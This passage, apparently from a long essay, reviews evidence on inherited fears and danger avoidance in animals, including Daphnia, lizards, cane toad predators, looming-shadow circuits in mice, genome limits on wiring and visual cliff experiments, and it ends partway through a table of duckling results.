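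Natural selection cannot encode fear of a disaster that kills every variant, however frequent or severe the disaster is. When a lake dries out completely, all its fish die, including any that were uneasy about falling water, so none leaves young to inherit the unease. Fish from elsewhere may later recolonise the lake, but they descend from ancestors that the drought never reached. All living animals come from lineages that escaped total destruction, so their lack of fear of an event is not evidence that the event is rare or harmless.

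### Water fleas hatched from old mud

*Daphnia* offer an unusually direct way to watch a danger prior evolve, because their resting eggs sink into the mud and can stay viable for decades. Researchers can date the layers of mud, hatch the eggs and raise animals from different decades under the same conditions. Any remaining differences in behaviour are then probably genetic.

In *Rapid, local adaptation of zooplankton behavior to changes in predation pressure*, Cousyn, De Meester and colleagues (2001) did this with eggs from a pond at Oud-Heverlee in Belgium. *Rapid evolution leads to differential population dynamics and top‐down control* gives the pond's history. Its owners built it in 1970 to farm fish but added none until after 1972. Between 1976 and 1979 they stocked more than 250 kilograms of plankton-eating fish per hectare. They then reduced stocking and ended it in 1993.

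Cousyn and colleagues measured how the hatched animals reacted to light, because a *Daphnia* that swims away from light stays deeper during the day. The inherited behaviour had changed along with the number of fish, mainly through a stronger reaction to light when fish kairomone was in the water. To check whether drift could explain this, the team examined stretches of DNA that do not affect fitness. The behaviour had diverged about ten times as much as these neutral markers, which is strong evidence for selection.

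Chaturvedi and colleagues later sequenced the genomes of 36 animals from the same pond, taken from periods with no fish, then many, then few. As fish numbers rose, only about 4 per cent of the variable positions changed significantly in frequency. Of these, 77 per cent shifted back towards their original frequency once the fish declined. Many of the reversals were individually too small to distinguish from chance, but 1,753 were statistically significant, compared with 994 in random reshufflings of the data.

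The first change took only about six years because nearly all the necessary variants were already in the pond before the fish arrived, so it did not depend on new mutations. Chaturvedi and colleagues calculate that as few as five founding animals from the surrounding region could have brought enough variation. The reversal was easier because none of the variants that selection seemed to favour had completely replaced its alternative.

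*Resurrecting complexity*, an analysis of 14 traits in the same water flea population, found that heavy predation mainly changed how the animals adjusted to signs of fish, rather than simply making them more timid. An animal that hides only when it detects fish avoids much of the disadvantage of hiding when there are none, which is useful in a pond where the danger varies. Hembre (2012), in *Evolution of predator avoidance in a Daphnia population*, studied eggs from a lake that had been stocked with rainbow trout every year since 1961, and found that selection favoured a more fixed avoidance response. This fits the idea that a constant danger makes a flexible response less useful, although the two studies involved different species of *Daphnia*.

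### Fence lizards and fire ants

Invasive species provide further natural experiments, because biologists often know when they arrived. Eastern fence lizards in the United States evolved without the red imported fire ant, a South American species that spread through the south-eastern states during the twentieth century. *Native eastern fence lizards change their bodies and behavior* (Tylan and Langkilde, 2023) describes how a lizard from a population with no history of fire ants typically lies flat and closes its eyes when ants attack. Its scales normally protect it, but fire ants push their stingers into the soft flesh under the scales.

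Langkilde (2009), in *Invasive fire ants alter behavior and morphology of native lizards*, compared lizards from places with different histories of fire ant invasion. Lizards from places where they had lived with the ants for some 50 to 70 years more often twitched their bodies to throw off the ants and then fled. They also had longer hind legs, which make the twitching more effective. Boronow and Langkilde (2010) reported that these lizards were no more resistant to the venom, so they depended on escaping it.

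Comparing wild populations cannot by itself separate evolution from learning, because lizards in long-invaded places have also grown up among the ants. Langkilde's project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, attributes the behaviour to both the lizards' own exposure to the ants and their ancestors'. It also reports that lizards with the new behaviour and longer legs survive less well where there are no fire ants. This is probably because twitching at every touch makes them more visible to predators that hunt by sight.

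### Snakes and quolls facing cane toads

People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935, and the toads' poison kills many of the predators that eat them. Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, studied red-bellied black snakes from areas with and without toads. According to Cane Toads in Oz's *Evolution caused by cane toads*, a page by Shine's research team, snakes from areas with toads refused to eat them, but roughly one in two of those from areas without toads seized the toad they were offered, which in most cases killed the snake.

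Phillips and Shine also tried and failed to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey, so learning is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The snakes from toad areas also tolerated the poison better, and repeated small doses did not produce this tolerance in other snakes. Phillips and Shine concluded that both traits had evolved, in fewer than 23 snake generations.

A simple calculation shows that this speed is plausible. Suppose that half of the snakes already had an inherited tendency to refuse toads, that young snakes always behaved like their parents, and that in each generation toads killed 20 per cent of the other snakes before they bred. The share that refused toads would then reach 99 per cent in about 21 generations.

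Northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators, have suffered much more. *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals* lists them among the species whose numbers have fallen sharply because they eat the toads. But a few populations in Queensland survived. Ella Kelly and Ben Phillips bred quolls from these populations in captivity and found that most of the young left toads alone without ever having met one. Young with only one parent from a toad-exposed population also tended to avoid toads, which suggests that the aversion is inherited.

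Selection may also affect how readily animals learn about a new danger. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* compared Australian rainbowfish from populations with and without cane toads. Fish from both learned to avoid toad tadpoles, but in a separate test with unfamiliar, bad-tasting pellets, only fish from the toad-exposed population significantly reduced their attacks. Their advantage was therefore not limited to toads, and in this they resembled the general learners that Mery and Kawecki bred. However, the wild fish's history was not controlled.

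Other predators have not adapted to cane toads in time. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted large monitor lizards of two species at 45 sites, some of which toads had occupied for up to 80 years. One species collapsed when toads arrived and had not recovered at most sites. The other was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more alternative food. Eighty years of strong selection may not be enough if few animals carry a useful variant or too few survive to rebuild the population.

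### When the danger disappears

Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people come close, a behaviour biologists call island tameness. He suggested that the animals had lost escape responses that wasted time and energy where there were few predators. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) tested the idea with data on 66 lizard species. Researchers had walked towards the lizards at a steady pace and recorded the flight initiation distance, the distance between the person and the lizard when it fled.

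Island lizard species let people come closer than mainland species did. Among the 25 island species, flight initiation distance (how close a person gets before the lizard flees) also fell as the distance to the mainland grew. Together with the lizard's body length and the approaching person's speed, distance to the mainland accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation. Cooper and colleagues excluded lizards that had become used to people, but the animals were wild, so some of the difference could reflect experience rather than inheritance.

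A University of Michigan team found a similar pattern within a single species, the Aegean wall lizard, on 37 Greek islands. According to Innovations Report's *Predators and Isolation Shape the Evolution of ‘Island Tameness,’ Providing Conservation Insights*, lizards fled sooner on islands with more kinds of predator and later on islands that had been separate from the mainland for longer. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports an exception. When researchers chased lizards on seven islands and a nearby peninsula, 58.2 per cent escaped on the islands but only 14.4 per cent on the peninsula. The paper suggests that introduced cats or specimen collectors might have made the island lizards warier.

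An unused fear should disappear faster the more it reduces the number of young an animal leaves. Fleeing from every large animal reduces that number even when none of them is dangerous. If wary animals leave 1 per cent fewer young as a result, the ratio of wary to unwary animals halves about every 69 generations. A fear of snakes has almost no effect where there are no snakes, because nothing triggers it. It might then disappear only through mutation and drift. If mutation removed the fear in one newborn in 100,000, the share of animals with it would take about 69,000 generations to halve.

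The psychologist Richard Coss found that some populations of Californian ground squirrels still recognised snakes and behaved cautiously around them, even though by his estimates they had lived without dangerous snakes for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Arctic ground squirrels, which had been without snakes for perhaps 3 million years, had largely lost this ability. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on reconstructing where the squirrels' ancestors and the snakes lived.

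The biologist Daniel Blumstein offers another reason why defences can persist after a predator disappears. Most prey face several predators, and the same vigilance or flight can protect them against more than one. Under his multipredator hypothesis, defences against different predators evolve together, so a single remaining predator can preserve defences against those that have gone. If all the predators disappear, the defences should all decay quickly.

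Tammar wallabies, a small species of kangaroo, provided a test of the hypothesis. On Kangaroo Island in Australia, where some predators remained, they still reacted to the sight of predators that no longer lived there. On Kawau Island in New Zealand, where wallabies had no predators, Blumstein and colleagues found that such responses had deteriorated after about 130 years. The Greek lizards fit the hypothesis less well, since their wariness declined gradually as the number of kinds of predator fell, instead of persisting until the last one had gone.

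Protecting a species from one danger can therefore remove its defences against another. Conservationists moved northern quolls to islands without toads, and *Population genomics of a predatory mammal reveals patterns of decline* examines the genetic effects of such moves over 16 years. In 2018 Jolly, Webb and Phillips reported that quolls on one predator-free island had lost their defences against predators within 13 generations. If wary quolls had left 1 per cent fewer offspring than bold ones in each generation, the ratio of wary to bold quolls would have fallen by only about 12 per cent in that time. Either caution reduced the number of offspring much more than that on the island, or chance played a part, for example because the few founders happened to be unusually bold.

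### Prey that have never met the predator

Biologists call island animals naive if they have lost their defences against a newly arrived predator or never had any. *What Need for Speed* reports that feral cats alone have caused at least 48 species extinctions on islands. In 2007 the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman pointed out that prey can be naive in different ways. Some do not recognise the predator at all, and others recognise it but respond in a way that doesn't help. Still others respond suitably but are too slow or weak to escape.

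Living alongside a predator does not guarantee that a species will evolve to recognise its scent. *From tameness to wariness* tested how lizards on Menorca react to the scent of snakes. The native lizard, which introduced predators have eliminated from the main island, reacted to snake scent no more than to an odourless control. It may have lost the ability to recognise the scent or may never have had it. An introduced lizard that shares the island with two species of snake also did not respond, but another introduced lizard moved slowly and waved its tail when it smelled one of those snakes.

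Naive prey can adapt if enough of them survive the predator's arrival. *Coupling phenotypic changes to extinction and survival in an endemic prey community* examined three native reptiles on Gran Canaria after the California kingsnake invaded. The two surviving species had changed in body features related to escape. The giant lizard, which was disappearing, showed no comparable change. This is only a correlation, and the survivors' bodies could have changed partly because the snakes ate animals of certain sizes. But we would expect this pattern if adaptation helps a population persist.

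### Misleading cues

A new environment can also turn an inherited response into a mistake. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap when a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but may now be a lit street. Similarly, the fence lizard's old defence of lying still gives fire ants more time to sting.

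Cane toads are an evolutionary trap for many Australian predators. Australia has no native toads, and most of its frogs are safe for these predators to eat. Pouncing on frog-shaped animals was therefore a good rule for quolls until the toxic toads were introduced in 1935. Unlike the traps in learning theory, an evolutionary trap need not be permanent. A population can adapt if some members behave differently and survive, as some quolls did.

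Selection has had little time to prepare people for new dangers such as guns and electrical outlets, which psychologists have used as modern cues in laboratory studies of fear. Homes have had electricity for only about five generations. If an inherited fear of outlets had given people a 1 per cent reproductive advantage over that time, the odds of a person having it would have risen by only about 5 per cent.

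## Unlearned alarms: looming shadows and predator smells

For a mouse, birds of prey meet all six conditions for natural selection to encode a danger. Hawks and owls have hunted mice for many generations, an attack from above gives a brief visual warning, and a mouse that runs for cover or freezes may survive. Laboratory mice react to a growing shadow overhead the first time they see one. Neuroscientists have traced this unlearned fear from the eye to the decision to run.

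### A dark disc overhead

An approaching object fills more and more of an animal's view, an effect biologists call looming. An animal can respond to looming without recognizing the object, because a hawk, an owl and a falling branch all produce the effect. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. After ten minutes under a plain grey screen, a black disc appeared directly above the mouse. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in 250 milliseconds, stayed at that size for another 250, and then repeated the sequence. An object 20 centimetres wide would appear to grow by the same amount if it approached from 5.7 metres to 57 centimetres away at about 20 metres per second.

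When ten mice saw an expanding disc, most ran to the nest, and three set off within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had reached its full size. The others froze, often until the display ended. All ten belonged to a strain that laboratories have bred since the 1920s, so the response had persisted through many generations without exposure to hawks.

Yilmaz and Meister varied the display to test whether any sudden change would startle a mouse. The same disc on a screen below the floor caused no escapes. No mouse fled within a second from a growing white disc, a shrinking white disc or a disc that darkened without growing, although some went to the nest later. Mice fled within a second when the original disc expanded at 35 degrees per second, fled later when it expanded ten times faster, and did not respond when it expanded ten times slower. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A simple threat-detection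 strategy in mice*, similarly describe an "alert range" within which looming triggers flight.

*Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* reports that shadows sweeping across the ceiling mainly made mice freeze, while looming ones mainly made them flee. These responses would suit the danger, since a bird that is still searching may miss a motionless mouse, but one that is already diving has probably seen it.

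The alarm is unlearned but not ready at birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days did not escape from the disc, though four of them froze. Their eyes had opened only a few days earlier, and they still moved slowly. Living conditions may also affect the response. When Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory from Harvard to Caltech, some of the mice housed at Caltech froze, whereas those housed at Harvard had always fled. They suspect that housing altered the animals' internal state.

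### From the eye to the decision to run

The mouse retina contains about 20 types of output cell, each responding to different features of the scene. Yilmaz and Meister suggested several types that might trigger the alarm, including the W3 cell. It responds more strongly to darkening than to brightening and is strongly suppressed when the background moves. W3 cells are also concentrated in the lower half of the retina, which receives light from above. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* later identified a cell one step earlier in the circuit, the VG3 amacrine cell, which responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of motion. It passes signals to W3 cells and to one other type of output cell.

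The retina sends these signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that combines sight with other senses. The colliculus connects directly to the dorsal periaqueductal grey, or dPAG, which starts the escape. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, a review, points out that mice do not always flee as soon as they detect a threat, even though this pathway is short. Some process between detection and action must determine whether a threat is strong enough to trigger escape.

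In 2018 Tiago Branco's laboratory in London explained this decision as a threshold. The researchers varied the contrast of the disc from 25 to 98 per cent. Mice fled less often from fainter discs, and when they did, they started later and ran more slowly. Neurons in the colliculus became more active as the threat grew stronger, whereas excitatory neurons in the dPAG became active only when the mouse escaped. The connections between the two regions are weak and unreliable, so it takes strong, sustained activity in the colliculus to set off the dPAG.

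When the team used light to suppress the collicular neurons in this pathway, mice fled in only 18 per cent of trials. A drug that silenced the dPAG made mice freeze instead of fleeing. Silencing the amygdala, which is important in learned fear, made four mice run more slowly but did not significantly change how often they fled.

According to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026), a report on a new preprint from the same laboratory, dPAG cells need thousands of times less input to fire than cells elsewhere in the brain. Some fire even when the mouse stays where it is. Whether the mouse runs depends on how many fire, and the researchers suspect that hunger or the surroundings can quickly change the number required. In *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) found constantly active inhibitory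 neurons in the dPAG that may help set this number.

Selection favours useful biases over accurate ones, so an animal may take alarm at faint shadows simply because running to cover did its ancestors little harm when there was no hawk. A low threshold for alarm therefore does not prove that the faint shadows its ancestors saw were often hawks.

### Deer mice with different thresholds

Two closely related North American mice show that evolution can change this threshold. The prairie deer mouse lives in dense vegetation, and the oldfield mouse in open fields with little cover. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2023), in *The neural basis of defensive behaviour evolution in Peromyscus mice*, tested animals descended from wild mice but born in the laboratory, so neither group had any experience of hawks. Both species were more likely to dart away as the disc became darker, but the oldfield mice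 needed a threat about twice as strong:

| Contrast of the disc | Prairie deer mice that darted | Oldfield mice that darted |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 5 of 20 | 4 of 18 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 4 of 23 |
| 100% | 24 of 27 | 19 of 27 |

The difference remained when the researchers removed the shelter, with 17 of 23 prairie deer mice darting but only 1 of 20 oldfield mice. It also appeared when they replaced the disc with an unpleasant ultrasonic sound. A third species, which often lives alongside the prairie deer mouse, also darted, so the oldfield mouse's tendency to stay still probably evolved more recently.

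Neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus responded similarly to changes in contrast in both species, so the two seem to detect the disc equally well. The difference lies further along the pathway, in the dPAG. Activity there rose before prairie deer mice started running, but in oldfield mice it was unrelated to running. When Baier and colleagues used light to activate excitatory dPAG neurons, prairie deer mice ran forward, while oldfield mice tended to slow down or stop. *How the Brain Decides to Flee or Freeze*, Neuroscience News' account of the version published in 2025, quotes Reinhard describing the change as an "evolutionary repurposing of neural circuits".

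A change at this point alters the response to both sights and sounds without any change to the eye or ear. The altered response also makes sense for an animal in an open field, where running attracts attention and there is often nowhere to hide. Baier and colleagues say only that the difference may have evolved by natural selection. Comparing two species cannot rule out chance, and the case would be stronger if other open-country mice had independently evolved the same response.

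### Predator smells

Odour can warn a mouse of a predator it cannot see. In 2011 David Ferrero, Stephen Liberles and colleagues identified one such odour, 2-phenylethylamine, a small molecule that forms when the body breaks down an amino acid found in protein. They measured it in the urine of 38 mammal species and found high levels in many carnivores, some of which produced over 3,000 times as much as the herbivores they tested. Rats and mice avoided the pure compound. Rats also avoided lion urine, but much less after the researchers used an enzyme to remove the compound.

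A single receptor can account for much of this prior. Each smell-detecting neuron in a mouse's nose generally has one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type send signals to the same few spots in the brain. If a receptor binds a molecule typical of carnivores, and those spots connect to circuits for avoidance, the mouse will avoid carnivores without any inherited description of a lion or a fox. In 2013 Adam Dewan, Thomas Bozza and colleagues tested this by deleting the gene for one receptor, TAAR4. The mice no longer avoided low concentrations of 2-phenylethylamine or the smell of predator urine.

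The survey of species matters as much as the receptor because it indicates that the chemical is a reliable sign of meat-eaters in general, which makes avoiding it useful. The aversion therefore extends to predators that the mouse's ancestors never met, such as lions, though the smell doesn't show whether the predator is hungry or still nearby.

Such responses can be flexible even though they are unlearned. Versace and Vallortigara describe how a stronger food odour activates additional receptors in fruit flies and can turn their unlearned attraction into aversion. Hunger also changes the flies' responses. In rodents, the defence varies with the sense that detects the threat. Laboratory mice seem to freeze more at a looming shadow than at a predator's odour, according to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear*. Yilmaz and Meister speculate that freezing works best against birds, which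 find mice by sight and sound, while running may be better once a predator is close enough to smell.

### Learning to ignore a shadow

A mouse that fled from every passing cloud would have little time to eat. In 2022 Stephen Lenzi and colleagues found that mice can quickly learn to stop fleeing from a harmless looming disc, and that the effect can last for weeks. These mice still fled from a threatening sound in the same place, so they had not simply become bolder.

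The learning depended on the animal's history of threats and escapes as well as on the number of harmless discs. In the contrast experiments by Branco's laboratory, for example, mice were as likely to flee in the second half of the trials as in the first. This may be because they could always run to the shelter and so, like the dogs that kept jumping after the shocks had stopped, did not find out that staying was safe.

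The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, or vLGN, a group of mostly inhibitory neurons deep in the brain, can stop mice from fleeing a looming shadow. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* reports that suppressing these neurons with light raised the median probability of escape from a faint disc from 22.7 to 52.1 per cent. Activating them with light during a looming disc reduced it from 100 per cent to zero, and the mice did not freeze either.

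In 2025 Sara Mederos, Sonja Hofer and colleagues showed how learning engages this brake. When they silenced certain visual areas of the cortex during training, the mice failed to learn that the disc was harmless. Silencing the same areas after training made no difference, so the cortex was needed to form the memory but not to use it. The lasting change was in the vLGN, where neurons responded more strongly to the disc because they were less inhibited.

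Learning therefore seems to inhibit the inherited alarm rather than erase it. In Bayesian terms, the mouse starts with a high estimate of danger and lowers it for one kind of shadow after enough harmless encounters. The lower estimate can be wrong, because a hawk that passes overhead without attacking gives the mouse the same evidence as a harmless disc.

### The hawk and the goose

Learned suppression also helps explain an experiment on how birds recognise hawks. In the 1930s the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen pulled a cardboard silhouette over young birds. It had wings, a short projection at one end and a long one at the other, so it looked like a short-necked, long-tailed hawk when it moved in one direction and a long-necked, short-tailed goose when it moved in the other. Tinbergen reported that the hawk alarmed the birds but the goose did not. Textbooks presented this as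 evidence that birds inherit an image of a hawk.

Later experiments did not support this. In 1955 Jerry Hirsch and colleagues found that inexperienced chickens reacted no differently to the two silhouettes. In 1961 Wolfgang Schleidt published experiments with young turkeys whose experience he had controlled. At first any shape moving overhead alarmed them, but they gradually stopped reacting to shapes they saw often. A shape they rarely saw continued to alarm them, whether or not it resembled a hawk. Lorenz and Tinbergen's birds had probably seen many geese fly over and few hawks.

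The turkeys apparently inherited a general alarm at things moving overhead, which experience then narrowed. This protects a bird wherever predators are rarer than harmless birds, as they usually are. Shape may still play a small part, at least in ducks. In 1980 Helmut Mueller and Patricia Parker reported that inexperienced ducklings' heart rates responded differently to hawk and goose models, although this does not show that the ducklings recognised a hawk.

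### What a genome can specify

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated that the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need about 3.7 million billion bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, which is roughly 600,000 times too few. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a complete list would take up a tiny fraction of its genome.

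Zador concluded that the genome of a large animal must contain rules for wiring instead of a list of individual connections. The looming alarm fits this well. A single rule that VG3 cells connect to W3 cells in a particular layer of the retina can apply to thousands of cells. Another rule, that W3 cells be denser in the lower retina, makes the eye more sensitive to small movements above the animal, so the genome doesn't need to encode what a hawk looks like.

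In 2024 Alexei Koulakov, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability such compression can preserve. They used a small artificial neural network as a "genome" that generated the connections of a much larger one. For some tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, the genome could be orders of magnitude smaller than the network it specified. Before any training, the larger network still performed nearly as well as a fully trained one. The limit on genetic information therefore does not rule out inherited detectors for fairly complex patterns. But the researchers optimised the small network directly, while natural selection works through differences in survival and reproduction.

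In his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that evolution could not have directly given people a fear of death. People learn the concept of death, and the pattern of connections that encodes it probably differs from one brain to the next. The genome cannot link a fear circuit to a pattern whose location is not fixed in advance. Turner concluded that many other values and biases must also develop through learning.

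These alarms are consistent with Turner's argument because none of them depends on a learned concept. In every mouse, a dark edge spreading across the retina activates the same cell types, and TAAR4 binds the same molecule. The alarms also limit what follows from the argument, because a mouse can inherit an effective defence against hawks without inheriting the concept of a hawk, provided that some simple feature reliably accompanies hawks. The disagreement is then over how complex an inherited detector can be. Koulakov's results suggest that it could be quite complex, but the turkeys show that at least one supposed detector was simpler than its discoverers believed. *Fast Detector/First Responder* (Soares, Maior and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that a pathway from the colliculus in primates is sensitive to snakes, which would be a more demanding case.

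In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a way for crude detectors to influence learned concepts. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a largely built-in part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains simple detectors and reactions. In his account, whenever the built-in part reacts, the learning part receives a training signal and comes to predict the reaction from whatever the animal was perceiving or thinking about at the time. When a hawk dives, for example, the alarm goes off and the animal learns which sights, sounds and places go with it, so the genome does not need to specify where the brain stores its concept of a hawk.

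Newborn chicks and babies seem to learn about faces in a similar way. Versace and Vallortigara describe a proposed inherited system that directs attention to anything with two eye-like spots above a mouth-like one, and a separate system that learns to recognise individuals. The inherited system only has to point the learning system towards the mother, so it doesn't need information about her individual appearance.

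The mouse experiments support Byrnes's account for fear as well. After Branco's laboratory repeatedly showed mice a high-contrast looming disc in one part of an arena, the time they spent there fell from 35.1 to 5.1 per cent. The probability that they fled when there was no disc also rose, from 3.2 to 12.2 per cent. Nothing had hurt them, so they had learned that the place was dangerous from the inherited alarm alone. Mederos and Hofer's results show that learning can also affect the alarm, since the cortex, which does much of the learning in Byrnes's scheme, can train a deeper brain region to restrain it.

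## The visual cliff and depth avoidance in animals

A cliff does not move or give off a scent, so an animal has to recognize it by how the ground ahead looks. In the 1950s, the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk developed a safe way to test whether newborns can do this. Their visual cliff was a table with a visible drop under one half, covered in glass so that the animal could not fall.

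### What the apparatus measures

In the visual cliff test, a board runs across the middle of a large sheet of glass. On the shallow side, a chequered pattern lies directly beneath the glass, which makes it look like solid floor. On the deep side, the same pattern lies several feet lower. The experimenter puts an animal on the board and records which side it steps onto. The glass supports the animal on both sides, so stepping onto the deep side does it no harm.

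The animal might be choosing a side by smell, sound or reflections in the glass. To check this, Gibson and Walk replaced the chequered pattern with plain grey on both sides, which removed the visible difference in depth but little else. Rats then showed no preference.

A consistent choice of the shallow side shows that an animal can tell the sides apart and prefers one of them. It does not show fear, since people walk around puddles without fearing them. An even split between the sides does not show that an animal cannot see depth, because it may see the drop and step off anyway. A claim of fear needs separate evidence, such as trembling or a faster heartbeat, and even that cannot reveal what the animal feels.

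### Animals that walk on their first day

Textbooks usually illustrate the visual cliff with a human baby. *The Visual Cliff's Forgotten Menagerie* (2015) points out that the first subjects were rats, and Gibson and Walk also tested chicks, turtles, lambs, kid goats, pigs, kittens, dogs and monkeys. They summarised the early results in *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), published in Scientific American, and gave a fuller account in a 44-page monograph, *A Comparative and Analytical Study of Visual Depth Perception* (1961).

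| Animal | Age | Behaviour on the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Chicks | Under 24 hours | None stepped onto the deep side |
| Lambs and kid goats | Under 24 hours | None stepped onto the deep side |
| Rats | From about 4 weeks | Nearly always chose the shallow side if they could not feel the glass |
| Kittens | About 4 weeks | Preferred the shallow side |
| Aquatic turtles | Not specified | About three-quarters chose the shallow side |

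The newborns provide the clearest evidence of an unlearned response. A kid that has been on its feet for a few hours has had almost no time to learn about drops, and it has never fallen off anything high. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* describes how animals froze when the experimenters put them directly on the deep side. In some tests, the experimenters lowered the patterned floor while a kid stood on the glass. The kid stiffened when the pattern dropped away and relaxed when it came back up. It did not learn from repeated trials that the glass was safe, although it could feel the solid surface under its feet.

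Rats gave more weight to touch. When the board lay close to the glass, they could feel the surface with their whiskers and stepped off on either side. When Gibson and Walk raised the board out of whisker reach, the rats chose the shallow side 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The drop looked much the same in both tests, so the rats on the low board could presumably see it too. This behaviour suits a nocturnal animal, which often has to find its footing in the dark.

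### How an animal sees a drop

Two visual cues distinguish the sides. More distant squares look smaller and more densely packed. They also shift less across the animal's view when it moves its head, an effect called motion parallax. If a chick's eye is 10 centimetres above the near pattern and moves 1 centimetre sideways, the pattern shifts by about 5.7 degrees. A pattern 1 metre below the eye shifts by about 0.6 degrees.

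Gibson and Walk separated pattern density from motion parallax by changing the size of the squares. They enlarged the squares on the deep side so that both patterns looked equally dense from the board. Rats and day-old chicks still preferred the shallow side, so motion parallax was enough. They then put large and small squares at the same depth, leaving density as the only cue. Rats preferred the larger squares, which would normally be closer, but chicks showed no preference. *visual cliff* (2008), a summary of the 1960 article, reports the conclusion that animals respond to motion parallax innately and may learn to use pattern density later.

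An inherited response to motion parallax can be quite simple because the same rule works on rock, sand or grass. If the ground ahead shifts much less than the ground underfoot, there is a drop.

### Rearing in the dark

Most mammals cannot take the test at birth. Rats and kittens are born blind and barely able to crawl, and by the time they can walk to an edge they have had weeks to learn. Biologists call such species altricial, and species that can move about independently soon after birth precocial. To prevent learning by sight, researchers raised some altricial animals in darkness and tested them soon after bringing them into the light.

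Karl Lashley and James Russell used this method in 1934, before the visual cliff existed, and found that dark-reared rats jumped harder when the gap was longer. But the rats had first practised jumping a short gap in the light, which might have taught them something about distance. The visual cliff needed no such practice. Rodkey (2010), in *Eleanor J Gibson*, reports that dark-reared rats chose the near side and avoided the far one, as normally reared rats do.

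Gibson and Walk kept kittens in darkness for their first 27 days. When the kittens came out, they stepped or fell off either side of the board about equally often and did not freeze on the deep side. After about a week in the light, they avoided the drop as reliably as other kittens.

The kittens' failure after dark rearing has more than one explanation, so it does not prove that they learn a response that rats inherit. Versace and Vallortigara note that darkness prevents the visual cortex of rodents from maturing normally and alters the development of inhibitory signalling there. If something similar happens in cats, the kittens may have been unable to see the drop well enough to avoid it. Even rats seem to need some light to keep the ability. In 1963 Stanley Nealey and Donald Riley described rats that lost depth discrimination after a much longer period of darkness and then recovered it.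 Success after dark rearing is easier to interpret, because it shows that the animal did not need to learn the response by sight.

Dark rearing also leaves animals free to walk around, so the rats had weeks of experience in moving, which may matter. Adolph (2000) writes that chicks and goats need no experience to avoid a large drop, but that human infants and other altricial species need a long period of moving about. An experiment in kittens tested the role of movement directly.

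### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the effects of seeing from those of moving. They raised pairs of kittens in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, then put each pair in a carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked around inside a striped cylinder while the other rode in a gondola at the opposite end of a bar. The mechanism copied the first kitten's steps and turns to the second, so both saw roughly the same moving stripes. Between sessions they lived in the dark, where both could walk freely.

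The active kittens went to the shallow side of a visual cliff on all 12 of their trials. The passive kittens divided their choices about equally between the sides. When the experimenters lowered them towards a surface, they did not stretch out their paws, although their eyes followed moving objects and their pupils reacted to light. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the same tests.

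Held and Hein concluded that kittens must see how the view changes when they themselves move. This fits the importance of motion parallax, since an animal can judge a surface's distance from its shift across the eye only if it knows how far it has moved. But a passive kitten may also have learned to ignore the stripes, because nothing it did affected them. In the 1980s Walk and his colleagues found that kittens held still could develop depth discrimination if they had something interesting to watch, such as racing toy cars. Moving while seeing may therefore help mainly because it makes a kitten pay attention.

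The quick recovery is important for the idea of a danger prior. The kittens probably needed experience to judge depth, but two days of ordinary movement were enough, and they then avoided the deep side without having to fall from a height first. The carousel experiment does not establish whether that avoidance was unlearned, because a kitten also learns something when it stumbles off its mother's back or a low step.

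### Ducklings that have to jump

If natural selection produced the avoidance of drops, that avoidance should be weaker in species whose young benefit from going over an edge. Wood ducks and mandarin ducks nest in tree holes, sometimes many metres up. Soon after hatching, the ducklings jump down to their mother. They are light enough to land safely, and a duckling that refused to jump would be left behind and starve.

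Kear, in *Experiments with young nidifugous birds on a visual cliff*, tested ground-nesting and tree-nesting species at the Wildfowl Trust in England. The birds were less than 24 hours old and came straight from the nest or incubator. The deep side had a drop of 20 centimetres. Ten birds of each species stepped off the board ten times each, and after the fifth step Kear turned the apparatus around in case the birds simply preferred one direction. These are some of her results:

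| Species | Usual nest site | Steps onto the deep side, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Partridge | Ground | 6 |
| Australian white-eye (a duck) | Ground | 13 |
| Pheasant | Ground | 14 |
| White-faced tree duck | Mainly ground | 19 |
| Red-billed tree duck | More often in trees | 22 |
| Mallard | Ground, with 8–10% above it | 23 |
| Muscovy duck | Holes at ground level or above | 36 |
| Mandarin duck | Holes above ground | 46 |
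| Comb duck | Holes above ground | 49 |
| Wood duck | Holes above ground | 54 |

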